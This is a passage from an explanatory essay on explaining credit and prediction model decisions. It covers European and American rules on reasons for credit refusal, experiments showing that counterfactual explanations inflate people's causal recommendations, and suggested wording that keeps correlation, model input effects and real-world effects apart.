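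Such an explanation is less useful for deciding what to do. The loan applicant would learn that the lender would have accepted her if her income had been £42,500 and her other data had stayed the same. But she could get the loan with an income of about £39,600, because her savings would grow along with her income. The judgment does not require a company to calculate this lower figure.

The word "actually" also matters. Dun & Bradstreet had given the customer information that suggested very good credit, but the assessment the phone company used was unfavorable. The court required an explanation of the difference. An input effect computed on a different model, even one that closely imitates the model in use, could fail this requirement.

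American law, by contrast, requires a lender that refuses credit to give "specific" reasons and to state the "principal" ones (CFPB, 2024). The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to relate to factors that the lender actually scored, even if the applicant can't see what a factor such as the age of her car has to do with credit. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

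For scoring systems, the commentary accepts two ways of choosing the reasons, along with any method that gives similar results. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average. The average can be that of all applicants or that of applicants who only just passed. Suppose the pass mark is 110:

| Factor | Applicant | All applicants | Applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
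| Income | 40 | 70 | 50 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 25 | 30 |
| Existing debt | 30 | 40 | 35 |
| Total | 80 | 135 | 115 |

She falls furthest short on income, by 30 points, when compared with all applicants, but on length of residence, by 20 points, when compared with those who just passed. A lender could lawfully put either factor first.

When a score is a sum of separate points, these shortfalls are marginal Shapley values with two different comparison groups, so the American rule is also about input effects. Choosing the reasons with conditional Shapley values would be risky, because they can assign a nonzero value to a factor that the system did not score.

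A notice that lists "income" doesn't state how much more income would be enough, whereas the European court's example would. The notice also doesn't guarantee that earning more would get the applicant accepted or make her more likely to repay.

The American duty to give reasons for a refusal still stands, though some of the guidance on it has been withdrawn. CFPB (2025) announced the withdrawal of 67 guidance documents in May 2025. The lists in PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) include a circular on refusals based on complex algorithms and another on the proper use of sample forms. The CFPB describes such guidance as non-binding, and the duty comes from the act and Regulation B. The October lawsuit challenges three changes to Regulation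 B, which concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes, and none of them concerns the reasons for refusal.

### How people read explanations

An explanation can be correct about a model and still mislead the person who receives it. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested this in two online experiments with 364 people in total.

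Participants had to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Of the nine factors they considered, some plausibly raise pay, such as an advanced degree, some seem irrelevant, such as an office plant, and others are more likely to result from high pay, such as renting a penthouse. The first experiment randomly assigned 93 people to three groups. A control group heard nothing about AI. A prediction group learned that an AI system used these factors and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. An explanation group was also told, for each factor, that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had had it.

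Everyone then gave three ratings from 0 to 100 for each factor:

- whether they would expect people with the factor to earn more,
- how confident they were in that answer, and
- whether they would recommend that Tom acquire the factor in the hope of earning more.

The expectation is about co-occurrence and the recommendation is about an action. The explanation group gave higher recommendations than the prediction and control groups (p < .001 for both), which did not differ detectably from each other (p = .74). Expectations were similar in the explanation and prediction groups (p = .36). The explanations seem to have changed people's beliefs about acting but not their beliefs about association. The groups did not differ significantly for the degree or for working in a different sector, both of which most people already recommended.

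The effect in the first experiment was small. Tešić and Hahn report η² = .03, meaning that the group accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in ratings, and they considered the experiment too small for an effect of this size.

The second experiment had 271 participants and added a warning for half of each group. The explanation group's version said that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations described these correlations, not what actually causes a higher salary. Without the warning, participants who saw explanations again gave higher recommendations than those who saw only predictions (p = .02). With the warning, the explanation group's recommendations were lower (p = .01) and no longer differed significantly from those in the prediction groups.

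Even with the warning, the explanation group gave higher recommendations than the control groups, so the warning did not bring people back to where they would have been without any AI. In this experiment, the prediction alone also raised recommendations above those of the control group, and the warning made no significant difference to people who saw only a prediction. Tešić and Hahn give no effect size for the warning and show the groups' ratings only in charts, so the p-values are evidence that it helped but don't measure how much. Both experiments used the same nine factors and a familiar subject. Tešić and Hahn expect larger effects where people know less to begin with, which is plausible, but neither experiment tested it.

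### Wording that keeps the levels apart

A general warning about correlation leaves readers to work out what each number means. It is better to write the sentence so that it can have only one meaning. For the study-hours example:

| Quantity | Wording |
|---|---|
| Co-occurrence | Students who studied an hour longer scored 2.5 marks more on average. |
| Input effect | If we enter one more hour and leave mastery and motivation unchanged, the three-input model's prediction falls by 1 mark. |
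| Action effect on the prediction | If students studied an hour longer, the predictions of the model with hours and mastery would rise by 2.5 marks on average. |
| Action effect on the outcome | If students studied an hour longer, their exam scores would rise by 1 mark on average. |
| Counterfactual for one student | With two more hours of study, this student would have scored 5.5 instead of 3.5. |

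The verbs help distinguish the three levels. "Students who studied" compares people, "if we enter" describes a test of a program, and "if students studied" describes a change in what people do. Each sentence also makes clear whether the marks are predicted or real, and the sentence about the input effect lists the entries that stay fixed.

"Effect", "impact", "driver" and "important" fit several rows of the table, so they need a noun after them, as in "effect on the prediction". "Associated with" is clear only if the writer says whether it refers to the outcome or the prediction.

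A refusal letter could say: "With an income of £42,500 and no other change to your application, our model would have accepted you. We have not assessed what would happen if your income rose." A hospital could replace "asthma lowers the risk of death from pneumonia" with a statement that pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others under the care they received there, which was often intensive care. A doctor who reads this statement can see that it doesn't apply to a patient she sends home.
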